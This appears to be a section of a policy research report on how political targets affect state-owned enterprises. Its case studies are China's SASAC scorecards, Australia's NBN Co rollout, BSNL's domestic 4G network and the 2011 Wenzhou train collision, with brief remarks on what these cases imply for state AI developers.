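Energy saving is the best-documented policy goal that SASAC turned into numerical targets. The targets are for energy intensity, the energy a company uses for each 10,000 yuan of industrial value added.

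| Five-year plan | Required cut in energy intensity | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 20% | Central SOEs exceeded the target; the country narrowly missed its own |
| 2011–2015 | About 16% | Central SOEs exceeded the target |
| 2016–2020 | No target for central SOEs | – |
| 2021–2025 | 15%, plus an 18% cut in carbon intensity | On course to meet both |

The results for the first two periods are from Leutert and Zhu, and those for the last are from the news site 环球网. All of them are based on official statements. An intensity target also allows total energy use to grow. If value added rises by half while intensity falls 20 percent, total energy use still rises 20 percent.

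The score seems to have had some influence. Since 2009 SASAC has rewarded companies that beat their energy targets and deducted points from those that miss them. Cao Peixi, then general manager of the power company Huaneng, said in 2013 that saving energy and developing clean power had earned "quite a few extra points". But guaranteed prices were making wind and solar very profitable, so Huaneng also had a commercial reason to build them.

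Meeting a target is less impressive when the company helped to write it. SASAC wanted renewables to exceed 50 percent of central SOEs' generating capacity by 2025. Three of the five largest power companies had met their own clean-capacity targets by 2024, but these differed from SASAC's. China Energy aimed for only 40 percent. State Power Investment Corporation promised more than 60 percent "non-coal" capacity, a category that includes gas and nuclear power. Its share was already 56 percent in 2020.

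Under a 2014 notice, SASAC can deny a company and its leaders a good evaluation for a single major breach of energy or environmental rules, however well they did on everything else. Officials call this a "one-vote veto". Major industrial accidents have a similar effect in the wider cadre system.

With a veto, SASAC does not have to measure how careful managers are, because it only has to notice an accident. Whether the veto deters managers depends on how much their choices change the chance of an accident and how much they would lose. Rushing a project might earn a manager 100,000 yuan in extra performance pay and raise the risk of a serious accident from 1 to 3 percent. If the veto wipes out 600,000 yuan of performance pay, the added risk costs the manager only 12,000 yuan on average. An accident would have to cost the manager more than 5 million yuan, counting pay, career and perhaps prison,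 to outweigh the extra pay from rushing. A severe veto also gives managers a reason to conceal an accident or play down its seriousness. At an AI developer, a veto would deter managers even less if the harm from a model spread slowly or investigators could not trace it to one release.

Managers with the same scorecard have also behaved differently. Leutert and Zhu distinguish champions, skeptics and mediators. Lu Qizhou, a champion, took China Power Investment into solar power in 2011, when most central SOEs considered it marginal. Yun Gongmin, a skeptic who had made his career in coal regions, expanded coal and gas at Huadian even though the company had early strengths in hydropower and wind. A court later convicted him of corruption linked to coal interests. Shu Yinbiao, a mediator, used his contacts from three decades at State Grid to get Huaneng's wind and solar plants connected to the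 grid. Clean energy rose from 33 to 40 percent of Huaneng's capacity between 2018 and 2022.

The three cases show that the scorecard leaves managers considerable freedom. One reason may be that the party's top bodies have not matched SASAC's energy targets with their own. Leutert and Zhu found no policy from the Central Organization Department or the Central Committee's General Office that expressly required SOE leaders to meet low-carbon goals. Promotion may therefore depend on other things, such as preventing blackouts. The cases were hand-picked, and market conditions changed a lot between them, so they are not evidence of how much a leader's background matters.

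### How much a good score means

Hove (2026), in *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and Decarbonization*, is more doubtful about the scores themselves. The study summarises a 2025 expert workshop and interviews, so it is better evidence of how insiders see the system than of how often the practices they describe occur.

Low-carbon development and green transition each account for about 20 percent of the available points, according to Hove, but the indicators are vague and companies can score well with easy measures. A rating for "political attitude" might make up another 15 percent and depend entirely on opinion. Other indicators are exact. For example, SASAC gives power-construction companies a target for the value of contracts they sign, and the companies divide it among branches and individual employees, while an environmental indicator may apply only to a whole department. The scorecard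 nominally covers every task, but the multitask problem remains because employees know which targets they are individually responsible for.

Hove also reports that officials at all levels may manipulate the rankings to spare the party and the biggest companies embarrassment. That could explain why the largest SOEs always do well, though they may also be better run. Even so, managers told Hove that the rankings matter to them. Managers of a central SOE do not want it to finish below a local one or a close competitor.

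### Cautious managers and heavy investment

One common complaint about this system is that it makes managers timid. Another is that it makes them spend heavily on whatever the leadership favours.

The first reason to expect managers to be timid is liability. Officials are liable for environmental damage for life, even after they retire. The party and government revised those rules in August 2026, and they apply to SOE leaders by analogy, according to 新华社's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《党政领导干部生态环境损害责任追究办法》* (2026). SASAC also holds managers accountable for life for major losses of state assets. Since January 2026 it has had a list of 98 situations, including research, in which managers must answer for losses, according to Ren's *New moves to tighten oversight at SOEs* (2025). A loss of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) counts as major, which is 0.5% of a 10-billion-yuan project.

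Managers are liable only if they broke rules or neglected their duties, so they should not be punished for an honest failure. But a manager cannot be sure how an investigator will see a decision ten years later. SASAC also requires companies to concentrate on their core business, which makes an unusual venture harder to defend. Hove thinks these pressures, along with careers spent in a single industry, could discourage innovation, but concedes that this is hard to establish.

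The evidence for heavy investment is stronger. Many SOEs told Hove that before 2015 they approved a project only if they expected it to return around 10 percent a year. This minimum, or hurdle rate, may now be closer to 3 or 4 percent. A plant that costs 10 billion yuan and lasts 20 years must earn about 1.17 billion a year to meet a 10 percent hurdle rate, but only about 0.70 billion to meet one of 3.5 percent. Interest rates in China also fell over this period, which would lower the hurdle rate at any company. Hove nevertheless sees growing pressure to put policy before profit, and links cheap capital and state guidance to overcapacity in power, steel, cement and electric vehicles.

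After power shortages in 2021 and 2022, officials put preventing blackouts ahead of almost everything else, and SOEs built many new coal plants, even in provinces with more coal capacity than peak demand. In 2023 the government began paying coal plants simply for being available. Companies can argue that because they built the plants on instruction, the state must ensure that the plants cover their costs. Lin, Cai and Li traced this soft budget constraint to policy burdens.

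The two complaints are compatible because they concern different decisions. A manager can defend a failed favoured project by pointing to the national plan, the ministry that approved it and the other companies that did the same, but has no such defence when a small experiment fails. Hove writes that accountability for losses may therefore push SOEs towards the largest projects with the widest political support. Large projects also take less time to evaluate per yuan spent, while energy efficiency and better software involve less spending and earn less credit. According to Leutert and Zhu, nearing retirement also leads some officials to gamble on big investments to win a last promotion and others to avoid deciding anything.

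This kind of caution protects managers from blame. It also protects the public when an accident would be visible and would trigger a veto, but not when the leadership wants something quickly and the danger is uncertain, because then the manager who objects takes the personal risk. A manager at a state AI developer with such a scorecard might well hold back an odd research project that no plan mentioned, but would have much less reason to delay a model that the leadership had asked for.

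## NBN Co and BSNL, two state telecoms with political rollout goals

China's central enterprises are accountable for dozens of targets at once, but two state telecoms in democracies each had one goal that ministers cared about more than the rest. Australia told NBN Co, which owns the national wholesale broadband network, to reach every home and business in the country. India told Bharat Sanchar Nigam Limited (BSNL), its state-owned phone company, to build a fourth-generation (4G) mobile network with Indian technology. Both companies were also expected to cover their own costs eventually. Australia's goal encouraged NBN Co to count homes as reached before it could serve them. The requirement to use Indian technology delayed BSNL's 4G launch for years.

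### One price for the whole country

The Australian government announced the National Broadband Network in April 2009, after earlier plans for faster broadband had failed. NBN Co sells retailers access to its lines, and the retailers sell broadband to households. The finance and communications ministers hold the state's shares. They set the company's goals in a December 2010 letter, Wong and Conroy's *Statement of Expectations*.

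NBN Co had to aim to connect 93 percent of premises by optical fibre and the rest by fixed wireless or satellite. It had to charge retailers the same basic price everywhere, so that cheap city lines would subsidise expensive rural ones. The ministers also wanted it to operate as a commercial entity and later to borrow without state support. Some of these requirements came from the Labor government's agreement with two independent MPs from rural seats, which included a uniform price and priority for regional areas. Labor needed their support because it had no majority after the 2010 election.

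NBN Co (2010) forecast a return of about 7 percent a year. The Australian Government compared this with an average of 5.39 percent on its ten-year bonds and said taxpayers would get their money back with interest. The forecast also helped keep most of the cost out of the deficit, because the government could record its money as an investment as long as it could expect a return.

NBN Co's need to earn a return shaped the prices it charged retailers. They paid A$24 a month for a basic line, plus a capacity charge that began at A$20 a month for each megabit per second (Mbps) that a retailer's customers shared. The company expected this charge to bring in more money as people used more data, but it also gave retailers a reason to buy too little capacity. A retailer with 1,000 customers could save A$20,000 a month by buying 1,000 Mbps instead of 2,000, and the customers would notice only when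 videos stalled in the evening. By 2017 slow evening speeds were a common complaint. NBN Co began offering cheaper capacity that December and started to phase out the charge in 2023.

Even with the capacity charge, NBN Co could not expect to earn 7 percent. The company and three consulting firms reassessed the project in late 2013. According to NBN Co's *Strategic Review* (2013), the all-fibre plan would return 2.5 percent at best. To earn 7.1 percent, the company would have had to raise prices by 50 to 80 percent, adding A$27 to A$43 to the monthly bill for a 50 Mbps plan, which then cost about A$75 to A$95. The increase needed would have been even larger because some customers would have left. The alternative was a subsidy of A$1.9 billion to A$2.5 billion a year.

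### Counting premises as passed

NBN Co's main measure of progress was "premises passed", the number of homes and businesses its network had reached. By September 30, 2013, it had passed 227,483 premises in established areas, 48 percent fewer than planned.

| Status in September 2013 | Premises | Typical wait for a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Connected and in use | 35,200 | None |
| Previously connected, now inactive | 770 | About a week |
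| Line into the property, no equipment inside | 13,772 | 1–3 months |
| Fibre past the property only | 104,235 | 5–7 months |
| Connection not yet possible | 73,506 | Unknown |
| Total "passed" | 227,483 | |

Almost a third of these premises could not get a service. Most of those were in apartment blocks and other shared buildings, where NBN Co needed the owners' approval. The company could count the flats once its fibre covered the area, before negotiating with the owners. The ministers' letter allowed it to list buildings it could not enter as "frustrated", but NBN Co did not report how many premises were in each class until shortly before the review.

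Its satellite target had a similar flaw. The plan counted 250,000 premises as passed by an interim satellite service that had room for only 48,000. By that definition, NBN Co would have reached 69 percent of its overall target for September 2013. The review counted only the premises the satellite could serve, which lowered the figure to 45 percent.

KordaMentha blamed the poor results partly on a "relentless focus" on premises passed, which is the multitask problem in a large construction project. Staff also said they feared contradicting senior colleagues, and some avoided putting decisions in writing. More ordinary causes contributed too, since NBN Co was a start-up with little construction experience and most projects of this size run late. The rollout was also speeding up. Parliament of Australia's *Review of the Rollout of the National Broadband Network* gives 46,078 established premises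 passed at the end of 2012, so the number rose almost fivefold in nine months.

Political pressure did not override every safety concern. From May to August 2013, concerns about asbestos stopped all repairs to the underground pits and ducts that NBN Co needed. The stoppage further delayed a rollout that was already late, with an election due in September. But the pits belonged to Telstra, by then a private company, and NBN Co had to wait while Telstra decided how to proceed. The stoppage is therefore weak evidence of what NBN Co's own managers would have done.

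### A new government and a cheaper network

The conservative Coalition won the election on September 7, 2013, after promising to finish the network sooner and more cheaply by using existing wires. Within weeks, NBN Co proposed cutting its June 2014 fibre target by almost half from its forecast four months earlier, according to ECD Online's *Government releases new NBN plan*. In *Strategic Review of the National Broadband Network*, the new communications minister, Turnbull (2013), accused Labor of repeating forecasts it knew were wrong. He told parliament that NBN Co's people should be able to work "without worrying whether they are contradicting a Minister's press release".

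The review recommended a mix of technologies. Fibre would run all the way to 26 percent of fixed-line premises. For another 44 percent, it would stop at a street cabinet or building, and existing copper wire would cover the last stretch. The remaining 30 percent would use upgraded pay-television cable. The review estimated that this network would need A$41 billion in funding and be complete in 2020. It estimated that the all-fibre plan would need A$73 billion and be complete in 2024, although a redesign could reduce the funding to A$64 billion and bring completion forward to 2023.

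An Australian Senate committee concluded that the review did not give the minister or the board enough information to change course. It wanted NBN Co to base its costs for the copper and cable options on discussions with the networks' owners and with suppliers. The ministers went ahead anyway, confirming the new model in April 2014 in *NBN Co to roll out new multi-technology mix* (Cormann and Turnbull, 2014). Gizmodo Australia reported that the new speed targets were at least 25 Mbps for all premises and 50 Mbps for 90 percent of those with fixed lines.

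Neither government met all its own targets.

| Target | Who set it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,129,000 established premises passed with fibre by June 2014 | NBN Co, with Labor's approval (2012) | Forecast cut to 357,000 in December 2013 |
| Fibre to 93 percent of premises by 2021 | Labor | Dropped after the 2013 election |
| 25 Mbps for the whole country by 2016 | Coalition (April 2013) | Dropped in December 2013 |
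| Mixed network complete by the end of 2020 | NBN Co's review (2013) | Declared complete on December 11, 2020 |

Turnbull openly dropped the 2016 promise, which was easier because he could blame his predecessors for the state of the project. The 2020 date was more realistic and NBN Co kept to it, but the network needed about A$51 billion in funding, A$10 billion more than the review had estimated. The government had capped its investment at A$29.5 billion. When that ran out, the government lent the company another A$19.5 billion, because private lenders were unlikely to provide the money without a state guarantee.

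### The pause in cable sales

In November 2017 NBN Co announced that it would stop taking new orders on its cable network from December 11. Customers had complained that their connections kept dropping out, and complaints to the industry ombudsman about NBN services had more than doubled in a year. The chief executive, Bill Morrow, expected the pause to delay cable connections by six to nine months. Technicians tested the lines and replaced faulty parts, and sales resumed in stages from April 2018.

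This is some of the better evidence for the dampening hypothesis. NBN Co gave up income to fix a defect, and the government, now led by Turnbull, accepted the decision. Morrow kept his job until later in 2018 and presented his departure as his own choice.

Still, the cable connections were unreliable rather than dangerous, and NBN Co had connected hundreds of thousands of homes this way before it stopped. Private companies withdraw faulty products too. The pause also didn't affect the government's main deadline, because NBN Co could keep building elsewhere and still finish in 2020. It would have been a harder test if repairing the cables had meant missing that date.

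### Finances and upgrades up to 2026

NBN Co had total revenue of A$5.9 billion in the year to June 2026 and earned A$4.46 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Depreciation reduced this to A$1.25 billion, and financing costs of about A$2.1 billion left a pre-tax loss of A$811 million. In 2010 the company forecast that it would make a profit on revenue of A$5.8 billion in the 2021 financial year. It reached that revenue about five years late and still does not make a profit. Net debt was A$27.5 billion, almost nine times annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

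Much of the current investment replaces copper that NBN Co chose to use after 2013. The company announced a A$3 billion upgrade in 2020 and financed it with private debt, according to iTnews' *Fibre now the "dominant" tech in NBN Co's network mix*. Labor returned to power in 2022 and committed A$2.4 billion to give another 1.5 million premises access to fibre. In 2025 the Australian Government promised up to A$3 billion more, alongside A$800 million from NBN Co, for the last 622,000 premises that depend on copper from a street cabinet. The combined funding is about A$6,100 per premises.

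By June 2026, fibre ran all the way to 3.3 million premises, or 40 percent of the fixed-line network. NBN Co's *More Australian homes and businesses to benefit from full fibre upgrades* (2026) estimates that more than 99 percent of the remaining copper premises will have access to fibre by December 2030, up from an earlier estimate of 95 percent.

The 2013 review expected copper-based connections to be replaced with fibre later. It estimated that this would cost less in present value than fibre from the start, provided the upgrade came at least five years later. Households also got faster broadband in the meantime. The later upgrade therefore does not by itself show that Australia paid for two networks because a new government wanted quick results. Whether the approach saved money depends on what an efficient fibre rollout would have cost after 2013, and NBN Co never built one on that scale.

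The government still sets targets for the network. It wants 94 percent of fixed-line premises to have access to speeds of up to 1,000 Mbps by 2030, according to the Australian Government's *Special Access Undertaking (NBN Transformation Projects) Government Policy Project Notice 2025* (2025). Normally the competition regulator, the ACCC, considers whether NBN Co's spending is prudent before the company can recover it through prices. Under the notice, the ACCC must treat spending on these upgrades as prudent, although it still checks whether NBN Co carries them out efficiently, according to the Australian Government's *NBN policy information*. The minister capped the construction spending covered by this rule below the company's forecast, and the ACCC supported the notice. The minister who helps set the target therefore also decides whether the upgrades are a prudent use of customers' money,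 whereas Norway leaves such judgments about Equinor to bodies outside the company's chain of ownership.

### The case for universal service

The best argument for NBN Co's mandate is that commercial carriers would not have served the whole country. In 2013 Turnbull said areas with about 1.5 million premises had little or no broadband, many of them outside the cities. He blamed this partly on private carriers, which had invested little in fixed lines for six years. He wanted cheaper technology than Labor did, but he kept the goal of reaching everyone.

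A national network also has benefits that do not appear in NBN Co's accounts. A farmer who can see a doctor by video saves a long drive, but the company earns only the price of the line. An August 2026 opinion article in Independent Australia argued that Australians should not judge public infrastructure by commercial accounts alone, and that the network should stay in public ownership. The Australian Government had decided in 2022 to keep NBN Co for the foreseeable future.

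The strength of this case depends on how the state pays for rural lines. Under a uniform price, city customers cover part of the cost without seeing the amount on their bills. A uniform price also means NBN Co needs protection from competitors that would build only in profitable suburbs. A direct subsidy for rural lines, like the compensation the OECD recommends for public service obligations, would show voters the cost. The 2010 government preferred a commercial return and a uniform price, and NBN Co had to reconcile the two.

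### India's requirement for domestic technology

BSNL was far behind its private rivals before the government became concerned about where its equipment came from. Bharti Airtel launched 4G in 2012, and Reliance Jio opened a national network in September 2016. BSNL offered 4G in only a few areas because the government did not approve a proper allocation of 4G airwaves for it until October 2019.

In March 2020 BSNL invited bids for equipment at about 50,000 sites. Indian manufacturers complained that the terms favoured foreign suppliers. In June, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on their disputed border, and the government told BSNL to avoid Chinese equipment. BSNL cancelled the tender in July. It then looked for a network with an Indian core, the central system that identifies users and directs their calls and data.

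No Indian supplier had a complete system ready. The state research centre C-DOT developed the core, Tejas Networks made the radio equipment, and Tata Consultancy Services put the parts together. BSNL had to test the system before ordering it for the whole country and did not place the main order until 2023. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the network on September 27, 2025. By then Jio and Airtel had been selling fifth-generation (5G) service for almost three years.

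The requirement explains only part of the nine-year gap between BSNL and Jio. The first three years passed before BSNL had the airwaves, and it was also short of money. Jio took about six years to launch after acquiring airwaves in 2010, as long as BSNL took after 2019. But Jio was building a national network from nothing, at a time when few phones could use 4G. BSNL already had towers and customers, and several foreign companies could have sold it working equipment. An ordinary purchase in 2020 would probably have given it a national 4G network two or three years earlier.

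### Rescue packages

BSNL could wait because the state kept it in business. The amounts in the table come from *BSNL to seek Rs 75,000 crore from finance ministry for capex* (Kumar, 2026).

| Year | Main purpose | Value (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Lower operating costs and other measures at BSNL and its sister company MTNL | About 690 |
| 2022 | New capital, debt restructuring and rural telephone service | About 1,640 |
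| 2023 | Airwaves for 4G and 5G | About 890 |
| 2025 | Investment in the 4G network | 70 |

The total is about 3.29 trillion rupees ($35 billion). For the 2023 package, the government allocated airwaves to BSNL rather than cash. In October 2026 Kumar reported that BSNL planned to ask for another 750 billion rupees.

A private operator could hardly have gone as long as BSNL did without a national 4G network. Aircel and Reliance Communications, two private carriers that struggled after Jio's launch, both entered insolvency proceedings. BSNL's soft budget constraint let it wait for Indian equipment, but taxpayers had to support the company while it lost customers to faster networks.

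### BSNL after the launch

When BSNL's 4G network launched, the Indian government overstated how many towers used Indian technology. *BSNL's Indigenous 4G stack embodies Swadeshi spirit* (2025), published by the government's Press Information Bureau, describes nearly 98,000 towers that all used it. But Outlook Business' *PM to Unveil BSNL's Homegrown 4G Stack on Sep 27* puts the number of BSNL sites with that technology at just over 92,600. Jio and Airtel built more than 4,700 of the other towers. The doubtful figures in Australia concerned coverage, but Indian ministers cared more about where the technology came from.

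The network was still useful. Tomás (2025), in *India launches first locally developed 4G stack*, reported that it served 22 million people and 26,700 villages, and that BSNL could upgrade it to 5G. TelecomTalk reported that it gave about two million users their first internet connection and carried nearly 4 million gigabytes of traffic a day. That is about 5.5 gigabytes a month for each person connected, compared with a national average of 24 gigabytes per mobile data user, according to the Press Information Bureau. Slow service could explain the difference, but many of BSNL's customers are also poorer and live in villages.

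BSNL has installed about 100,000 towers, ordered another 25,000 and plans to add 50,000 more. A telecommunications department official told Kumar that BSNL needs at least 350,000 to improve the network. The planned expansion would give it only about half that number, so the official's estimate suggests that customers will have gaps in coverage for some time.

BSNL had around 90 million registered mobile subscribers in 2025, less than a tenth of the market, but not all of them seem to be paying customers. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned 17.2 billion rupees from consumer mobile service. ANI's *BSNL Q1 Revenue Rs 4,418 Crore, Up 10%* (2026) gives an average monthly revenue of 102.7 rupees per user, which implies about 56 million users if both figures cover the same customers. Jio and Airtel each earned more than 200 rupees a month per user in 2025.

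Whether BSNL makes a profit depends on the definition. According to ANI, it made an operating profit of about 75 billion rupees in the year to March 2026. Business Standard's *BSNL proposes ₹77K cr capex over next 5 years to break even* (2026) reports a loss of 46.4 billion rupees for the same year, using figures from a parliamentary committee. The operating figure probably leaves out depreciation, a large cost for a company that has just built a network. BSNL expects spending to rise by more than revenue in the current year, increasing its loss to 59.5 billion rupees. It aims to break even on operations by the year to March 2029, three years earlier than it previously projected.

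### The case for technological independence

A country that buys its telecom equipment abroad depends on foreign suppliers for spare parts and software updates, which the suppliers' governments can cut off. A hostile supplier might also be able to spy on the network or shut it down. These were real concerns for India after the 2020 border clash. Indian officials now say India is the fifth country to develop its own 4G system, which Indian companies can try to sell abroad.

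New suppliers also need a first customer, and few private operators would risk a national network on equipment that nobody had used at scale. The state therefore had to use a company it controlled. BSNL bears the cost of the delay, but much of the benefit goes to the suppliers and to national security, so BSNL's accounts understate what India gained from the spending.

The policy has given India only limited independence from foreign suppliers so far, because more than nine in ten Indian mobile subscribers use other operators, which still buy much of their equipment from companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. The government could have let BSNL buy foreign equipment for most of the country while testing the Indian system in a few states. Indian suppliers would have received smaller orders, but BSNL's customers would have had 4G sooner.

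### How the targets moved the launch dates

Labor judged NBN Co by how many premises it passed and when it would finish. The company could improve its figures by moving on to the next street, even if people in the last one were still waiting for a connection. India set a condition that BSNL had to meet before it could launch, and the company lost customers for years while engineers worked on the equipment. A political target can therefore speed up a launch, at least on paper, if it sets a deadline for users or coverage, or delay it if it specifies how the product must be made.

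BSNL's delay complicates the redirection hypothesis, which treats political targets mainly as a source of haste. But it does not support the dampening hypothesis, because the delay had little to do with caution. The engineers spent the extra years getting a new system to work at all. BSNL could have bought proven foreign equipment and launched earlier with less technical risk.

Governments can combine the two kinds of target, for example by asking an AI developer for a national model by a certain date and requiring it to train the model on domestic chips. Training on those chips might take up much of the time before the deadline. Developers can complete safety testing only once the model is finished, so the two targets together would leave less time for testing than either would alone.

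## The Wenzhou train collision and deadlines in a state monopoly

On the evening of July 23, 2011, a Chinese high-speed train ran into the back of another near the eastern city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Investigators found that state bodies had installed signalling equipment without testing it properly, at a time when China's leaders were in a hurry to build railways. Customers of NBN Co and BSNL lost time and money because of political targets. The Wenzhou crash is a rare chance to check whether political deadlines also led a state enterprise to neglect safety.

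### One ministry in charge of everything

China's Ministry of Railways owned most of the network, ran the trains, and wrote and enforced the safety rules. *Boss Rail* (Osnos, 2012) describes a ministry with its own police and courts and almost no outside supervision. It was a government department, but its 18 regional bureaus sold tickets and carried freight much as a state-owned enterprise would. Airlines and coaches competed for its passengers, but no other company could open a high-speed line first, so the pressure to build quickly did not come from a rival railway.

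The ministry had economic reasons to hurry. Railways had fallen behind the growth of the economy and struggled to meet basic demand, according to *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012). Liu Zhijun, the minister from 2003 to February 2011, also wanted to build before land, labour and materials became more expensive.

A central SOE, China Railway Signal & Communication Corporation (CRSC), supplied the signalling. Its research institute in Beijing designed the LKD2-T1, the computer that controlled signals around Wenzhou South station, and another subsidiary manufactured it. The railway ministry was both the customer and the authority that approved the equipment. In Norway, by contrast, the officials who inspect Equinor's platforms do not work for the ministry that owns its shares.

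### From the lightning strike to the collision

Railways commonly detect trains by passing a weak electric current through each section of track. A train's wheels short the circuit, the current stops reaching the detector, and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire has the same effect, so a fault should stop traffic, a principle engineers call fail-safe.

The LKD2-T1 was not fail-safe. According to the official investigation report, lightning blew a fuse in the unit that collected track data. The computer should then have treated the track as occupied, but it kept using the last data from before the failure, when the track was empty. Lightning also damaged a track circuit, which began sending erratic codes to passing trains.

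Two trains were heading for Wenzhou South, with D3115 ahead of D301. Most of the times below come from *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, by Li, Tang and colleagues.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:27–19:34 | Severe lightning strikes the area |
| 19:51 | D3115 reaches Yongjia, the station before Wenzhou South |
| 20:12 | D301 reaches Yongjia |
| About 20:22 | D3115's automatic protection system stops it on the faulty section |
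| 20:24 | The dispatcher lets D301 leave Yongjia |
| 20:29 | D3115 starts moving again |
| 20:30 | D301 hits D3115 at 99 km/h |

A station technician noticed three faulty signals but missed a fourth that was wrongly showing green, Railway Gazette reported in its summary of the official findings. Zhang Hua, the dispatcher in Shanghai, warned D3115's driver about the fault and told him to drive by sight and stay below 20 km/h if he met a red signal. But after the protection system stopped the train, the driver needed more than seven minutes to restart it. He called the dispatcher six times and the station called him three times, but no call got through.

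Zhang was handling at least ten trains. His screen showed the line ahead as clear, and he sent D301 on without telling its driver about the fault. When D3115 moved slowly onto a section with a working circuit, it reappeared on the screens. A dispatcher radioed a warning to D301, but less than a minute later the trains collided on a viaduct. Four carriages fell about 20 metres. The official count was 40 dead and 172 injured, out of about 1,630 people on board.

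Staff could still have prevented the crash. Zhang knew about a fault but did not confirm that D3115 had arrived. The repair crew left the damaged equipment in use while working on it. Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang was tired and overloaded and trusted the equipment to fail safely.

### How the equipment got onto the line

Osnos reports that, according to investigators, CRSC developed the equipment over six months, starting in June 2007. It passed inspection in 2008, won first prize in an industry competition for new technology, and was installed in stations across the country. Beijing Review (2011) reported that the equipment at Wenzhou South had been in use since September 2009.

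The official report found failures at every level. According to Han (2012), the institute never set up a formal development team and did not fully assess or test the finished system. CRSC, the main signalling contractor for the line, failed to oversee the institute. The ministry then allowed the equipment into Wenzhou South before anyone had tested it sufficiently.

The technical failings fit this account. *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System* (Cai and Wu, 2013) cites the report's findings that the design documents were deficient, that the finished software did not match the design, and that it did not take the proper fail-safe measures in abnormal conditions. Li and colleagues add that the developers started from an unfinished product and did no complete hazard analysis. The institute approved the work on the basis of an oral report.

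A test that cut power to the data unit while a train was on the track would probably have exposed the flaw. It stayed hidden through nearly two years of ordinary service because the software worked as long as the fuse was intact. Unlike Mexico's Olmeca refinery, the signalling could start work on schedule despite a dangerous fault, and so could an AI model that fails only in rare conditions.

### Which deadlines are on record

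The building programme served a national political target. Osnos reports that Liu took charge in 2003 of plans for about 12,000 kilometres of high-speed line. In late 2008, to fight the global recession, China's leaders more than doubled spending on high-speed rail and raised the target to about 16,000 kilometres by 2020. Liu told a conference in 2009 to "build more railways, and build them fast".

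The clearest example of a politically timed opening is a different line, the Beijing–Shanghai railway. It opened at the end of June 2011 to coincide with the Communist Party's 90th anniversary, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology*. Osnos adds that the ministry cut a year from the construction schedule, and that delays and power failures disrupted the first weeks of service.

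Speed was also a matter of prestige. The fastest trains ran at 350 km/h, and days before the crash a ministry spokesman called China's technology the most advanced in the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China pledges open, transparent inquiry of train crash* (2011). In 2010 the chairman of a Japanese railway company had complained that China ran its trains 25 percent faster than Japan would allow. He also accused China of copying Japanese designs, so he had a commercial interest in criticizing it. D301, however, was travelling at less than a third of 350 km/h when it hit D3115.

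Other claims about pressure come from interviews. An unnamed ministry manager told Osnos that high-speed staff had been warned that further delays would affect their bonuses. An engineer, also unnamed, said the whole construction process was so compressed that he could not tell which step had received too little time. Wang Mengshu, deputy chief of the committee that investigated the crash, said on the record that the maintenance staff were not familiar enough with their jobs and "didn't dare" to stop the trains.

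### How strong the link is

Political haste probably contributed to the approval of untested equipment, but nobody has published an order to skip a test to meet a deadline. Li and colleagues, drawing on the official report, ministry documents and interviews with railway experts, conclude that the ministry rushed to meet or beat its schedule and paid too little attention to safety. CRSC had about 1,300 engineers and more work than they could handle. According to Yang and Cao, the government admitted after the crash that it had expanded the network too quickly. Railway Gazette noted that the official report discusses whether rapid construction contributed to the faults, but not whether similar problems existed elsewhere.

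Bad management could have produced some of the same failures without a deadline. Investigators described an office that lost files, and a slower schedule might not have improved its record-keeping. Corruption may also have weakened the checks, since Liu and several colleagues were under investigation over railway contracts and the official report criticised the bidding for this equipment. Serious accidents also happen on railways without a building boom, such as the 1998 high-speed derailment in Germany that killed 101 people.

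The anniversary opening cannot explain the design flaw, because the equipment at Wenzhou was already almost two years old. At most, the opening made staff more reluctant to stop trains on the night of the crash. That claim depends on Wang's opinion and one anonymous manager, so it is weaker than the case against the building programme as a whole.

The accident therefore gives the redirection hypothesis some support. The inadequate testing and the targets are both well documented, but the connection between them is an inference. That inference is better supported than the one about maintenance at Pemex, because investigators traced a particular fault back to the officials who approved the equipment.

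### Slower trains and fewer approvals

After the crash, the authorities at first hurried again. Workers buried parts of the wreckage the next day, and the line reopened in less than two days, before anyone had explained the fault. The party's propaganda department told editors to play the story down. But passengers had been posting from their phones, and a presenter on state television went off script to ask whether anything in China was safe.

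The government then slowed the railway down. Sheng Guangzu, Liu's successor, apologised on July 24 and ordered a two-month safety check, and the ministry dismissed three officials of the Shanghai bureau. On August 10 the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to lower operating speeds, according to the timeline in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011). It also suspended approvals of new high-speed lines. Trains running at 350 km/h slowed to 300, and those running at 250 slowed to 200. The ministry recalled 54 trains to test sensors that could stop them unnecessarily. By early September its own review had listed nearly 170 problems.

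The investigators published their report on December 28, three months later than expected. They held 54 people responsible, including Liu, who had already lost his post over corruption. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) reports that several were to lose their party positions, but that the cabinet statement did not mention criminal penalties. Like SASAC's veto for serious violations, these punishments came only after the harm had occurred.

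The ministry had borrowed heavily, and Yang and Cao report that a financing crisis, as well as safety concerns, slowed construction. They expected the long-term plan to survive, and it did. A year after the crash, the ministry was telling its subsidiaries to prepare for higher speeds, including 320 km/h on lines then limited to 300, according to the South China Morning Post's *A year after Wenzhou, top speeds go back up*. Experts were still reviewing that proposal. Regular service at 350 km/h did not return until 2017, when new trains began running at that speed between Beijing and Shanghai.

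### The end of the railway ministry

In March 2013 China's parliament voted to abolish the Ministry of Railways. The Ministry of Transport took over planning and policy. A new National Railway Administration, which reports to that ministry, became the safety regulator. A new state company, China Railway Corporation, took the trains, the tracks and debts of more than 2.6 trillion yuan. Debt and corruption were at least as important to this reform as the crash.

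The regulator now has powers directly relevant to what went wrong at Wenzhou. *高速铁路安全防护管理办法* (2020), a set of transport ministry rules, puts it in charge of supervising high-speed rail safety nationwide. Under *铁路设备质量安全监督管理办法* (2023), companies that make signal-control software and equipment need a licence, and the regulator supervises the quality and safety of railway equipment. In *“7·23”旅客列车事故的重要启示*, Sun (2012) had recommended tighter control over the development and approval of new railway products.

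The separation is less complete than Norway's. The company and the regulator answer to the same central government, which still wants new lines. Senior officials also move between the two. Lu Dongfu, the first head of the National Railway Administration, left in 2016 to run China Railway Corporation. A regulator who may later run the company has a reason not to make enemies there.

### The safety record since 2011

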